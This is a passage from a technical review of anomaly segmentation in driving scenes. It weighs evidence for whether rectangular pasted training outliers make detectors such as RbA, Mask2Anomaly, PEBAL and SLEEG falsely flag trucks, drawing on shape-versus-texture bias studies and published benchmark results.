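Tanh maps each class's support to a value from 0 to 1. A score near zero means the pixel has little support for any class, and a strongly negative score means it has strong support for at least one.

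Adding up the support for all classes matters most where the network splits its support between classes. The simpler rule, one minus the support for the strongest class, raises false alarms at the border between a car and the road. The made-up values below show how RbA avoids these false alarms, and the drawback of doing so.

| Pixel | Support from known classes | One minus the strongest | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
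| Inside a car | car 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| Border of car and road | car 0.5, road 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Mattress | car 0.05, road 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Tractor | truck 0.5, car 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

RbA gives the border pixel a lower outlier score than the inside of the car, which removes the false alarm. But the tractor's outlier score is now as low as the car's, because RbA adds the tractor's class scores of one half for truck and one third for car.

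Nayal and colleagues report that RbA fails to mark tractors and boats as outliers because they resemble known vehicles, although it detects parts of them. It also misclassifies distant animals as pedestrians and a toy car on the road as a real one. These errors are the opposite of flagging ordinary trucks as outliers, and arguably more dangerous, since a missed obstacle can lead to a collision.

The two errors are hard to reduce together. A tanker with 0.5 support from truck and 0.3 from bus would get the same RbA score as the tractor in the table, so no threshold could accept the tanker and flag the tractor. Nayal and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they compare their method with PEBAL and DenseHybrid, two detectors that also learn from pasted outliers. PEBAL segments the boats and tractors but raises more false alarms elsewhere, while DenseHybrid detects only patches of these objects.

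Part of the difficulty comes from how classes are labelled. Bevandić and colleagues (2021) criticise test sets that treat trains as outliers and buses as inliers, or rickshaws as outliers and cars as inliers, because the objects in each pair look so similar. Tractors and trucks pose the same problem. Whether a detector should flag a large, boxy vehicle depends on a labelling decision that cannot be inferred from the vehicle's shape.

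The reasoning behind RbA is also weakest for trucks. The rule assumes that each class has its own query, which accepts or rejects a pixel independently. To test this, Nayal and colleagues hid every query except the one that specialised in a given class and measured segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes. Accuracy barely changed for most classes but fell for rare ones such as truck, bus and train, whose queries evidently depend on other queries. An unusual truck might get less support from those other queries and so look more like an outlier. That would be a rare-class problem and would not require boxes in training, but Nayal and colleagues did not test whether it happens.

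### From pixels to masks

Another detector, Mask2Anomaly, builds on the same network. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues argue in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* that detectors which score each pixel separately produce noisy scores and many false alarms, especially along object edges. Scoring whole regions, or masks, should encourage a detector to treat each object as a whole.

Predicting masks did not by itself keep false positives low. With the simpler scoring rule in the table, plain Mask2Former had an FPR95 of 89.4% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. Rai and colleagues changed the network so that each query also attends to the background outside its region, and fine-tuned it to separate known classes from COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes. These two changes lowered the rate to 24.1%, and a final filter lowered it to 9.5%.

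The filter sets the outlier score to zero wherever the network predicts "stuff" (shapeless regions like sky or vegetation), except road. It doesn't change the scores of "things" (countable objects such as cars). This makes sense for finding lost cargo, which is a thing and usually lies on the road. But the filter doesn't remove a false detection on a truck if the network classifies it as a truck, because trucks are also things.

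Mask2Anomaly had an average FPR95 of 6.7% across five test sets, compared with 16.8% for DenseHybrid, the next best. But on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where flagging a truck counts as an error, its FPR95 was higher than DenseHybrid's, at 14.6% compared with 9.8%.

RbA also has low false-positive rates, but its rule only partly explains them. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, PEBAL had an FPR95 of 38.0% in its original form. When Nayal and colleagues rebuilt it on their own Mask2Former network, the rate fell to 7.2%, close to RbA's 6.9%. When they ran RbA with an older feature extractor, ResNet-101, its rate rose to 37.2%. So on these photographs the network mattered far more than the rule. The rule did matter on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the rebuilt PEBAL had a rate of 25.6%, compared with 6.3% for RbA.

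The most informative version of RbA for the box hypothesis was trained without outliers. Its FPR95 on the anomaly track was 15.9%, and pasted shapes cannot have caused those false alarms. Fine-tuning on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes lowered the rate to 11.6%, so that kind of pasting helped overall. It might still have increased false alarms on trucks, which the overall rate would not show.

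### Which inliers the detectors flag

Boxy objects do not dominate the published examples of false alarms, as they should if the box outline were the main cause. Nayal and colleagues show that PEBAL and DenseHybrid, both rebuilt on Mask2Former, flag people and bicycles that RbA correctly ignores. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* shows RbA flagging roadside vegetation and distant buildings. Of these four kinds of object, only buildings are box-shaped. The examples do not rule out a box effect on trucks, but they show that ordinary objects are also flagged for other reasons.

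The results tables in these papers give a single false-positive rate for each test set. A count of false alarms by class would be much better evidence than examples, but the tables don't include one. The filter in Mask2Anomaly does allow a rough split into two groups. Removing the scores on stuff classes other than road cut the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%, so at least 14.6 of the 24.1 points, about 60%, came from regions the network classified as such stuff. The share could be higher because, if the filter also erased some real outliers, the threshold had to drop to catch 95% of them, which would have added false alarms elsewhere. The remaining 9.5 points cover road, people and every kind of vehicle together, so the figures don't show how many came from trucks.

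Such a total could easily hide false positives on trucks. If trucks made up 0.5% of the inlier pixels, flagging every truck pixel would raise a detector's false-positive rate by only half a percentage point. The total also omits some errors. On Lost & Found, the 2021 Zagreb detector flags the camera car's bonnet and noise at the image borders, but the benchmark ignores many of those pixels.

Overall rates for the same detector vary from paper to paper. Rai and colleagues report an FPR95 of 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly on the anomaly track, while *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* lists 3.3%. For RbA, the two published figures are 11.6% and 5.8%. The papers may have used different images or different versions of the models. With differences this large, a small change in one of these numbers is weak evidence of a change in how detectors treat trucks.

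The published failure figures don't show how often detectors flag ordinary objects. Researchers choose these figures to illustrate a weakness or to contrast with a new method, and WildDash deliberately collects difficult images. One scene with flagged trucks proves that the error occurs, but the detector could be flagging one truck in three or one in a thousand.

Counting how often detectors flag ordinary objects would need little new data. The 500 Cityscapes validation images already have class labels for nearly every pixel and contain no pasted objects, so researchers could fix a threshold, run a detector and count the flagged pixels in each known class. Repeating this on labelled WildDash images would show how the counts change with unfamiliar cameras and countries. A high count for trucks would not show the cause, and researchers did not blame box-shaped training outliers in any of the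 cases above.

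## Experiments on shape and texture in segmentation models

A detector can only flag a truck for being box-shaped if its network uses outlines, and one experiment suggests that many image networks make little use of them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images by repainting an object of one class with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 classes. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 22.1%, so most of its matching answers followed the texture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to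 81%.

Later work disputes this measure of shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background of such images but kept the object's silhouette unchanged. Measured shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Local shape in this sense includes a square corner but not a whole box outline, so if a detector has learned anything about boxes, it may be their corners.

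All of this concerns networks that name the main object in a picture. There is less work on segmentation networks.

### When a segmentation network learns shape

Zhang and Mazurowski (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, trained small segmentation networks on synthetic images of polygons, each 100 to 150 pixels across, on textured backgrounds. The networks had to mark a target polygon that always had the same shape. In the basic version, a second polygon of random shape was a distractor and all textures were random, so only shape distinguished the target. Other versions added a second cue, either by giving the target one of five textures that nothing else in the image had or by removing the distractor so that the target was the only object.

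The figures below are the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

| Cues available in training | Ordinary test images | Non-shape cues removed | Target rotated or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Shape, texture | 0.990 | 0.288 | 0.900 |
| Shape, only object | 0.993 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.999 | 0.398 | 0.976 |

When shape was the only cue, the network worked well on unfamiliar textures but failed almost completely when the target was rotated. Adding any other cue reversed this pattern. Zhang and Mazurowski conclude that a segmentation network learns shape only when no other cue identifies the object.

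This result counts against the box hypothesis if it also holds for pasted outliers, which have foreign texture and a paste border too. But texture was as reliable a cue as shape in the synthetic experiment, because five textures marked every target and appeared nowhere else. Pasted ImageNet boxes contain thousands of different surfaces, some of which (lawn, taxi paint) also occur in street scenes. The outline of a pasted box may therefore be a more reliable cue than its texture, a case the synthetic experiment doesn't cover. The paste border is a stronger objection to the box hypothesis, because every pasted outlier has one.

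When the network trained on lone targets was given two polygons, it generally marked both, even when the second had a completely different shape. Zhang and Mazurowski suspect that it had learned to mark any foreground object of about the right size. A detector with a similar rule would flag trucks because they are large and stand out from the background, whatever their outline. This rule is harder to learn from street scenes than from the synthetic images, because street scenes are full of cars that also stand out but are labelled as inliers.

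Zhang and Mazurowski also defined an index of shape use. For each altered test set they calculate the relative loss, P = 1 − (overlap on altered images / overlap on original images), then rescale the losses with a softmax so that they add up to one:

index = (loss from rotating + loss from shuffling image patches) / loss from removing other cues

The index is 2 if all three losses are equal. It was 4.49 for the network trained on shape alone and between 1.22 and 1.90 for the others.

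The index also depended on the size of the network's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one internal unit. In networks with receptive fields 140 and 210 pixels wide, the index dropped suddenly once the objects outgrew the field. The Zagreb patches, at about 162 pixels, are too wide for the first network's field but fit in the second's. Since the Zagreb detector also draws on a wide area, their size alone probably wouldn't stop it from learning a box.

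Another test used target shapes bent by increasing amounts. Networks trained on identical shapes lost accuracy much faster than those trained on shapes with some variation. That strengthens the case for comparing false alarms on trucks seen square-on and at an angle. It also suggests that geometric augmentation could teach a detector a looser shape rule rather than stop it from relying on shape. Shape was still the only useful cue in these tests, so they don't show which would happen with pasted outliers.

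### Training on one cue at a time

Polygons are a long way from traffic. Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, took real street scenes apart and trained a separate network on each cue:

- For contours, an edge-detection program turned every photograph into a line drawing.
- For shape with colour, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but not across them. Fine texture disappears and the larger forms remain.
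- For texture, they cut patches of each class out of the photographs and stitched them into mosaics. They then divided a blank image into random polygons, called Voronoi cells, and filled each cell with the mosaic of one class. The network had to name the class of each cell, and the cell's shape was no help.
- For colour, they restricted the network to one pixel at a time.

They trained every network from scratch and tested it on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. The table gives segmentation accuracy, again as average overlap out of 100, for a convolutional network (DeepLabV3) and a transformer (SegFormer). Transformers are a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image. The colour-only test used a small convolutional network.

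| Cues in the training images | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 11.3 | – |
| Contours only | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Shape and brightness | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Everything except colour | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Everything | 65.2 | 66.4 |

Shape with colour did about twice as well as texture with colour in the convolutional network, and the order was nearly the same in the transformer. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the gap was small (61.5 versus 56.5). Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates.

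The score of 13.4 for contours is surprisingly low, since a person can identify most of a street from a line drawing, but the network had never seen a photograph. When Mütze and colleagues turned the test photographs into drawings too, it scored 55.8, compared with 48.5 for shape and colour under the equivalent test. This shows that a segmentation network can recognise much of a street by its shapes, as the box hypothesis requires. However, the polygon experiments suggest that such networks don't use shape this way when texture is also available.

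A contour drawing can also include lines inside the outline, such as a truck's windscreen, doors and wheel arches. Geirhos and colleagues likewise count contours inside the silhouette as part of an object's shape. None of the "shape" scores in this literature measures the outer outline alone, which is the only part that a truck shares with a pasted rectangle.

The texture network worked mainly on classes that cover large areas, such as road, vegetation and buildings, while the network trained on shape and colour worked on most classes. In the simulator, the texture network found most of the pixels in large stretches of road, where the shape network did poorly. Shape should therefore matter a good deal in recognising a truck in the middle distance, which is a compact object, but it may matter less for a truck that fills half the frame.

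Mütze and colleagues also separated pixels near a class boundary (within four pixels of another class) from those further inside. The figures are the percentage of pixels labelled correctly.

| Test images | Boundary, shape | Boundary, texture | Interior, shape | Interior, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 56.5 | 37.2 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| CARLA | 70.4 | 47.9 | 82.6 | 89.8 |

Both networks also had colour information. The shape network performed better at boundaries in both datasets, but the texture network performed better inside objects in CARLA, which Mütze and colleagues attribute to the simulator reusing a small number of distinctive textures. They trained another model to combine the two networks pixel by pixel, and it generally gave shape more weight near boundaries and texture more weight inside large regions.

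The box hypothesis holds only if the outline influences pixels well inside a truck, because those make up most of a flagged truck. If detectors weigh cues as this combined model does, an outline effect should be strongest at the vehicle's edge and fade towards the middle. This pattern would be easy to look for in existing outlier maps, although a paste-border effect might also produce it.

### A shape score for finished models

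The networks above were built to learn from one cue. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, instead tested 23 segmentation models that had been trained in the normal way. Their shape images came from edge-enhancing diffusion. For the texture images, they divided each test image into 32 Voronoi cells and filled every cell with a piece taken from a random place in the same image, with the labels to match. This destroys the layout of the scene and most object shapes but keeps the surfaces. The score is

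S = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

where Q_S and Q_T are the model's segmentation accuracy on the shape and texture images, and s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the models compared. Heinert and colleagues read a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape.

| Model and feature extractor | Original images | Shape images | Texture images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 15.4 | 36.6 | 0.371 |
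| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 0.421 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | 80.8 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 0.480 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 83.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 0.571 |
| SegFormer, MiT-b4 | 81.9 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 0.579 |
| SETR, ViT-L | 76.2 | 39.1 | 29.1 | 0.653 |

These are Cityscapes results for six of the models. The models in the last three rows use transformers as feature extractors, and all three score above 0.5. They did about twice as well as the convolutional networks on the shape images, and two of them also did better on the texture images.

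A score above 0.5 means that a model favours shape more than the average model does. Such a model can still be less accurate on shape images than on texture images, because the formula divides by the average accuracies, and the published figures imply that the average model did about 1.4 times as well on texture images as on shape images. Mask2Former with Swin-B therefore scored 0.571 despite being slightly more accurate on texture images. On ADE20K the same kind of model scored 0.502, even though its accuracy on shape images was about double its accuracy on texture images (30.6 against 15.6), so scores from different datasets can't be compared directly.

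The two Mask2Former rows matter for outlier detection because RbA and Mask2Anomaly build on that network. Replacing the ResNet-101 feature extractor with the Swin-B transformer raised accuracy on shape images from 21.1 to 39.7. Nayal and colleagues found that RbA produced far more false alarms on web photographs with ResNet-101 than with Swin-B. Shape may have had little to do with that difference, because the transformer was also better with texture and held up better against noise and changes of contrast.

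The evidence that shape helps against image corruption is somewhat better. Across the models tested on Cityscapes, Heinert and colleagues found that robustness to corruption had a rank correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on shape images, 0.53 with accuracy on texture images, and 0.50 with accuracy on the original images. The last figure suggests that part of the shape result may simply reflect better models overall. Still, if some trucks are flagged because of domain shift, networks that use shape well might flag fewer of them.

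### Synthetic training and near-infrared cameras

Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, used the same score to measure how synthetic training images affect shape bias. Near-infrared cameras work day and night, but few labelled images exist for them, so synthetic data is attractive. One part of the study covered car interiors. In the other, they trained models on street scenes from the video game GTA5 and tested them on near-infrared images of Seoul.

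They changed the synthetic images in two ways. The first used an image generator, tuned on a few dozen real near-infrared pictures, to make the images look like the target camera's output. The second, stylisation, divides an image into Voronoi cells and repaints some of them in the styles of random paintings, while leaving the scene's geometry in place. In its strongest form, it repaints the whole image in one style.

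| Training images | Interior: DeepLabV3+ | Interior: SegFormer | Interior: Mask2Former | Road: DeepLabV3+ | Road: SegFormer | Road: Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real near-infrared | 0.620 | 0.489 | 0.410 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.537 |
| Synthetic | 0.296 | 0.394 | 0.399 | 0.430 | 0.301 | 0.601 |
| Synthetic, fully stylised | 0.513 | 0.637 | 0.595 | 0.437 | 0.516 | 0.684 |
| Synthetic, near-infrared look, 8 cells stylised at 25% | 0.508 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.564 |

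Inside the car, synthetic training lowered the shape score of all three models compared with real training, though the difference for Mask2Former is negligible. On the road, it lowered only SegFormer's score. The other two models scored higher, which Stillger and colleagues attribute to the texture half of the score. Textures learned from a colour video game were of little use on near-infrared images, so accuracy on the shuffled images was very low, and a low Q_T raises the shape score even if the model is no better at using shape.

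Full stylisation raised the shape score in all six columns, by between 0.007 and 0.243. The milder treatment in the last row lowered it for two of the three road models. One of these, DeepLabV3+, reached its best accuracy on real road images with this milder treatment, 50.4 compared with 21.6 for plain synthetic training, even though its shape score fell from 0.430 to 0.388. A large improvement on real images therefore does not require a higher shape score.

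The source of the training images affected the shape score about as much as the choice of network did. Detector papers usually name the network but don't report a shape score, so a reader can't infer from the architecture how much a particular detector relies on shape.

### From known classes to an outlier head

A texture bias on these scores doesn't rule out a box shortcut, because they all measure how a network tells known classes apart. Road and vegetation differ in texture, so a network can separate them without relying much on shape. An outlier head learns from different labels, and when the training outliers are pasted rectangles, the outline is far more useful for predicting those labels than for naming classes.

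Convolutional networks also encode shape information that an outlier head can use. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) froze ImageNet-trained networks that preferred texture and trained linear classifiers on their internal layers, using cue-conflict images. The classifiers could identify both shape and texture. Shape information was still substantial in the last convolutional layer but declined in later layers. *Shape or Texture* (2021) attached a small read-out module to frozen networks and trained it to segment objects. With three convolutional layers, the module extracted about as much shape from an ImageNet-trained network as from one trained end to end on the task. An outlier head is a similar read-out module. In the Zagreb model, the outlier and class heads both train the features they share, so the outlier head can strengthen a cue as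 well as read it.

Unlike detectors with a separate head, RbA calculates its outlier score from the support for known classes, so the score it gives a truck depends on how the network recognises trucks. If the network recognises them largely by their surface, an unusual surface will reduce the support for "truck" and raise the outlier score.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on ten classes and tested them on cue-conflict images, which pair a shape with a conflicting texture. When a known shape had an unknown texture, ResNet-50 named the shape correctly in only 22.0% of images, and a transformer did so in 31.7%. When an object outside the ten classes, such as a truck, had the texture of a known one, ResNet-50 gave the texture's class 70.3% of the time. In a road scene, the first failure could become a false alarm on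 an oddly painted truck, and the second a missed obstacle. Their own network, which penalises texture during training, named the shape correctly in 30.1% of images in the first test and gave the texture's class 40.5% of the time in the second. The classifiers had to choose one of the ten classes and couldn't answer "unknown", so none of these numbers is a detection rate.

Raising shape bias looks like a sensible way to make detectors like RbA less likely to flag odd trucks. For a detector with its own outlier head trained on boxes, it could make flagging either more or less likely. Suppose two kinds of shape evidence affect the log-odds that a region is an outlier. A box outline adds 2, while recognisable truck parts (cab, mirrors, wheels) subtract 3 for a complete truck but only 0.5 for a bare trailer seen from behind. Everything else contributes −1.8. Suppose also that training raises the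 weight of all shape evidence by half.

| Vehicle | Log-odds before | Outlier probability | Log-odds after | Outlier probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete truck | −1.8 + 2 − 3 = −2.8 | 0.06 | −1.8 + 3 − 4.5 = −3.3 | 0.04 |
| Bare trailer | −1.8 + 2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.43 | −1.8 + 3 − 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.61 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. The truck becomes less likely to be flagged, while the trailer crosses the threshold of 0.5. A higher shape bias helps vehicles with identifiable parts and hurts those with few features beyond a box shape. These effects can't be separated in the published scores, which count parts and outline together.

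The method used to raise the shape bias also matters. If researchers stylised complete training scenes after pasting, random painting styles would cover both the road and the pasted dog, so foreign texture would no longer mark the outlier. The detector could then use only the rectangle, the seam and whatever it could recognise of the dog, which is close to the condition in which Zhang and Mazurowski's networks did learn shape. Stylisation could therefore create the shortcut that people might hope it would remove. Stylising only the data for the class head avoids this problem, though if the heads share features, outlines may still become easier for the outlier head to pick up.

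None of these studies measured shape bias on an outlier head. The closest is *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), which tested both shape bias and outlier detection in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. CLIP models had a strong shape bias, which weakened after fine-tuning on ImageNet. For outlier detection, the kind of training data mattered more than the amount. But the study scored whole images, and its models were not trained on pasted outliers.

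*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures to make 256 unfamiliar objects, then tested whether networks matched them by shape or by texture. ResNet-50 and two transformers relied more on shape than their untrained versions did. For most models, though, shape bias fell as the objects got larger, and some relied more on texture at the largest sizes. Outline may therefore matter least for large pasted patches and nearby trucks, which would weaken the box hypothesis.

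In principle, Heinert and colleagues' score could be adapted simply by replacing segmentation accuracy with the AP of the outlier map, but the test images would cause problems. A Voronoi-shuffled street scene consists of 32 straight-edged pieces pasted next to each other, and a detector trained on pasted rectangles might flag the whole scene. It might also flag the smoothed images.

A better experiment would shuffle only the surface inside a truck's outline, then do the same to a car and a stretch of wall. The truck and the wall would both contain seams, but only the truck would have the outline of a free-standing box. If the truck's outlier score rose much more than the wall's, the cause could still be the loss of its recognisable parts rather than its outline. The car is therefore needed as a second comparison, because it also loses its parts but has a less box-like outline.

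## Experiments that change the size and outline of training outliers

Another way to test the box hypothesis is to keep the same network and change the size or outline of its training outliers. If the rectangular outline makes a detector flag trucks, training on other outlines should reduce those false alarms. Several groups have varied size or outline, mostly to raise AP and lower FPR95, but they usually changed something else at the same time. None of the studies below reports how many vehicle pixels a detector flags.

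### Pasting itself

Pasting outliers into road scenes has by far the largest effect. In the 2019 tests by Bevandić and colleagues, it raised AP on pasted animals from 2.94 to 45.96. Cropping the ImageNet photographs to the bounding box before pasting added less than a point (46.83), although it removed much of the background. In 2021, Bevandić and colleagues averaged 50 rounds of testing and found a smaller effect, from 3.5 without pasting to 34.9 with it.

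Pasting puts the outliers inside a road scene, gives them a visible outline and a paste border, and shrinks them to 5% of the scene, all at the same time. The animals in the test images had the same kind of border, and Bevandić and colleagues don't report the comparison on photographs of real obstacles.

Other design choices also changed AP substantially while the pasted boxes stayed the same. In the 2021 tests, a network that only detected outliers reached 15.0, compared with 34.9 for the two-head model, which suggests that learning to classify the known classes helps a network recognise outliers. A model with a separate yes-or-no output for each known class reached 49.1 but segmented somewhat less accurately. In 2019, changing only the feature extractor varied AP on pasted animals between 36.9 and 56.2. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two published detectors is therefore very weak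 evidence about the shape of their training outliers.

### Patches of random size

The comparison of patch sizes is better controlled, because Bevandić and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and the same source of outliers. For one model, every patch covered 5% of the scene, so a square patch was always about 162 pixels wide. For the other, they drew the size at random between 0.1% and 10% of the scene, which makes a square patch between 23 and 229 pixels wide.

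| Test data | AP, fixed size | AP, random size | FPR95, fixed size | FPR95, random size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 25.4 | 36.9 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, test | 15.7 | 21.2 | 76.9 | 36.9 |
| Fishyscapes Static, test | 82.9 | 86.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| StreetHazards | 18.6 | 19.7 | 79.1 | 56.2 |

Both measures improved on all four test sets, and segmentation accuracy hardly changed. If Bevandić and colleagues sampled patch sizes uniformly from the range, the average patch still covered about 5% of the scene, so the improvement doesn't come from more outlier pixels.

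The obvious explanation is that random sizes bring the training outliers into the range of the real obstacles. Outliers fill 0.23% of the pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the gains are largest, while each fixed patch fills 5% of a training scene. Bevandić and colleagues plotted performance against obstacle size and found that even the model trained with random patches did better on large obstacles than on small ones. Part of the weakness on small obstacles comes from the output, which has a quarter of the input's resolution in each direction, so the smallest training patch is only about six output pixels wide.

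The gains on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes with foreign objects in them, are less impressive than they look in the table. The model with random patches still had an FPR95 of 56.2%, compared with 38.1% for a model trained without any outliers and scored only by its class confidence. Combining the random-patch model's outlier probability with class confidence, using the product described earlier, lowered the rate to 30.9%. This was a bigger improvement than the one from random sizes, and it required no change to the patches. All the training inliers were computer-generated and all the training outliers were photographs, so the model could have separated them perfectly by detecting photographs, and it may have learned to do so. That rule is useless on the test images, where the outliers are computer-generated too.

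These gains don't show that the detector flags fewer vehicles, since AP and FPR95 can both improve while every truck's outlier score stays the same. The hardest outliers, which set the FPR95 threshold, are probably the tiny obstacles that small patches help with. With fixed-size patches, catching 95% of the obstacle pixels in the validation set meant flagging 90% of all other pixels, which makes that threshold impractical for driving. Bevandić and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate at 0.5, the threshold their models use.

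Every patch in this experiment is also still an upright rectangle, so a box-shaped outline predicts the outlier label as reliably as before. If the box hypothesis is right, random sizes should cause more false alarms on signs, windows and distant trucks. A detector trained only on boxes 162 pixels wide might not flag a road sign or a distant truck, but the random sizes start at 23 pixels and cover these too. There is no reason to expect such an increase if the earlier errors came from a poor match in size or from rare inliers. The low FPR95 on Fishyscapes Static doesn't suggest an increase, but signs, windows and distant trucks cover too little of the image for the overall figure to rule one out.

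### Objects cut along their masks

Cutting outliers along their masks removes their rectangular outline. In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced a version of this method, AnomalyMix, to train the PEBAL detector. They cut the labelled objects out of 297 COCO images that contain no Cityscapes classes, transformed the objects and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes. Every pixel of a pasted object gets an extra "unknown" label.

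Tian and colleagues were responding to an earlier method, not to a problem with boxes. That method had trained on complete COCO images, in which almost every pixel was an outlier. They argue that this makes training unstable and removes the road context that the network needs to keep naming known classes correctly. The Zagreb group had found something similar with ImageNet.

PEBAL scores a pixel by its free energy:

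E = −log Σ exp(f_k), summed over the known classes k

where f_k is the network's raw score for class k. Energy is low when at least one known class fits well. Training pushes inlier pixels below −12 and outlier pixels above −6. It also lets the network choose "unknown" instead of a known class, but divides the credit for that choice by E². At an energy of −12 the divisor is 144, and at −6 it is 36, so choosing "unknown" earns four times as much credit on a pixel that already looks foreign.

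On the Lost and Found test set, PEBAL reached an AP of 78.3 and an FPR95 of 0.8%. With the same AnomalyMix outliers and a simpler loss, the network had an AP of 69.0 and an FPR95 of 8.0%, so changing the loss alone cut the FPR95 to a tenth. Because every model in this comparison used AnomalyMix, the results don't show whether its mask-shaped outlines helped. Tian and colleagues don't compare masks with boxes, or rotated objects with upright ones. They also point out that road may be the only inlier class evaluated in this test set, in which case flagging a truck would not worsen the scores.

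Another of their experiments bears indirectly on outlines. They limited the outliers to a random share of the COCO classes, down to a single class, and repeated each setting with six random seeds. One class, such as laptops or clocks, supplies far fewer outlines than sixty. On the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP was 53.6 ± 3.7 with one class and 57.9 ± 2.8 with 75% of the classes, while FPR95 was 7.0% ± 2.0 and 5.1% ± 1.7, respectively. The difference was clearer on the pasted objects of the Static set, where AP was 85.8 with one class and 91.9 with 75% of the classes.

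PEBAL lost fairly little performance when the outlines and surfaces of its training outliers became much less varied, which counts against the idea that PEBAL needs a wide range of outlines. However, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned only the last block of the network and left the features unchanged. A detector that retrains all its features, as the Zagreb models do, has more opportunity to learn the shape of its training outliers and could be more sensitive to it.

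### Squares against polygons

The most direct test of outline comes from Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*. Their method, SLEEG, uses no foreign images at all. It takes pieces of other Cityscapes scenes and pastes them where they don't belong, on the theory that a piece of building in the middle of the road is abnormal because of its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

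1. Crop ten rectangles at random from other training images.
2. Find the Harris corners in each rectangle, which are points where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and cut out the smallest polygon that contains them all.
3. Paste the polygons at random positions in the scene.
4. Score the pasted pixels with the current detector and split them into a high and a low group. Pixels in the high group keep the outlier label, and training ignores the rest.

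The last step, which Tu and colleagues call mask refinement, deals with pasted pieces that happen to fit their surroundings, such as road pasted onto road. It splits pixels into two groups by their detector scores, using the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. For example, if four pixels score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the split falls between 0.2 and 0.8. Because the detector's scores are unreliable at first, the step uses the segmentation network's free energy instead for the first 6,000 of 40,000 training steps.

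Tu and colleagues trained the detector with squares and with polygons, each with and without refinement. They also tried using the "void" regions of Cityscapes as outliers. These regions are real parts of the scenes that belong to none of the 19 classes.

| Training outliers | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void regions | 47.3 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 69.1 |
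| Squares | 45.7 | 25.4 | 18.2 | 67.9 |
| Squares, refined | 62.5 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 47.8 |
| Polygons | 61.9 | 13.3 | 35.9 | 44.8 |
| Polygons, refined | 70.9 | 10.9 | 38.1 | 42.6 |

The Lost & Found figures are for the Fishyscapes validation set. Without refinement, replacing squares with polygons raised AP by 16 points on Lost & Found and by 18 points on Road Anomaly, and it cut FPR95 by a third to a half. Tu and colleagues explain that training on squares tends to teach the detector a "useless shape-related prior". This is very nearly the box hypothesis, and the effect is large and in the direction that hypothesis predicts.

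But the polygons differ from the squares in content as well as outline. Plain road, sky and walls have few corners, so cutting around the corners tends to remove these areas from the edges of a patch and keep the detailed parts. Plain areas are also the most likely to blend in wherever they are pasted, yet in a square they are all labelled as outliers. The gain could therefore come from removing bad labels.

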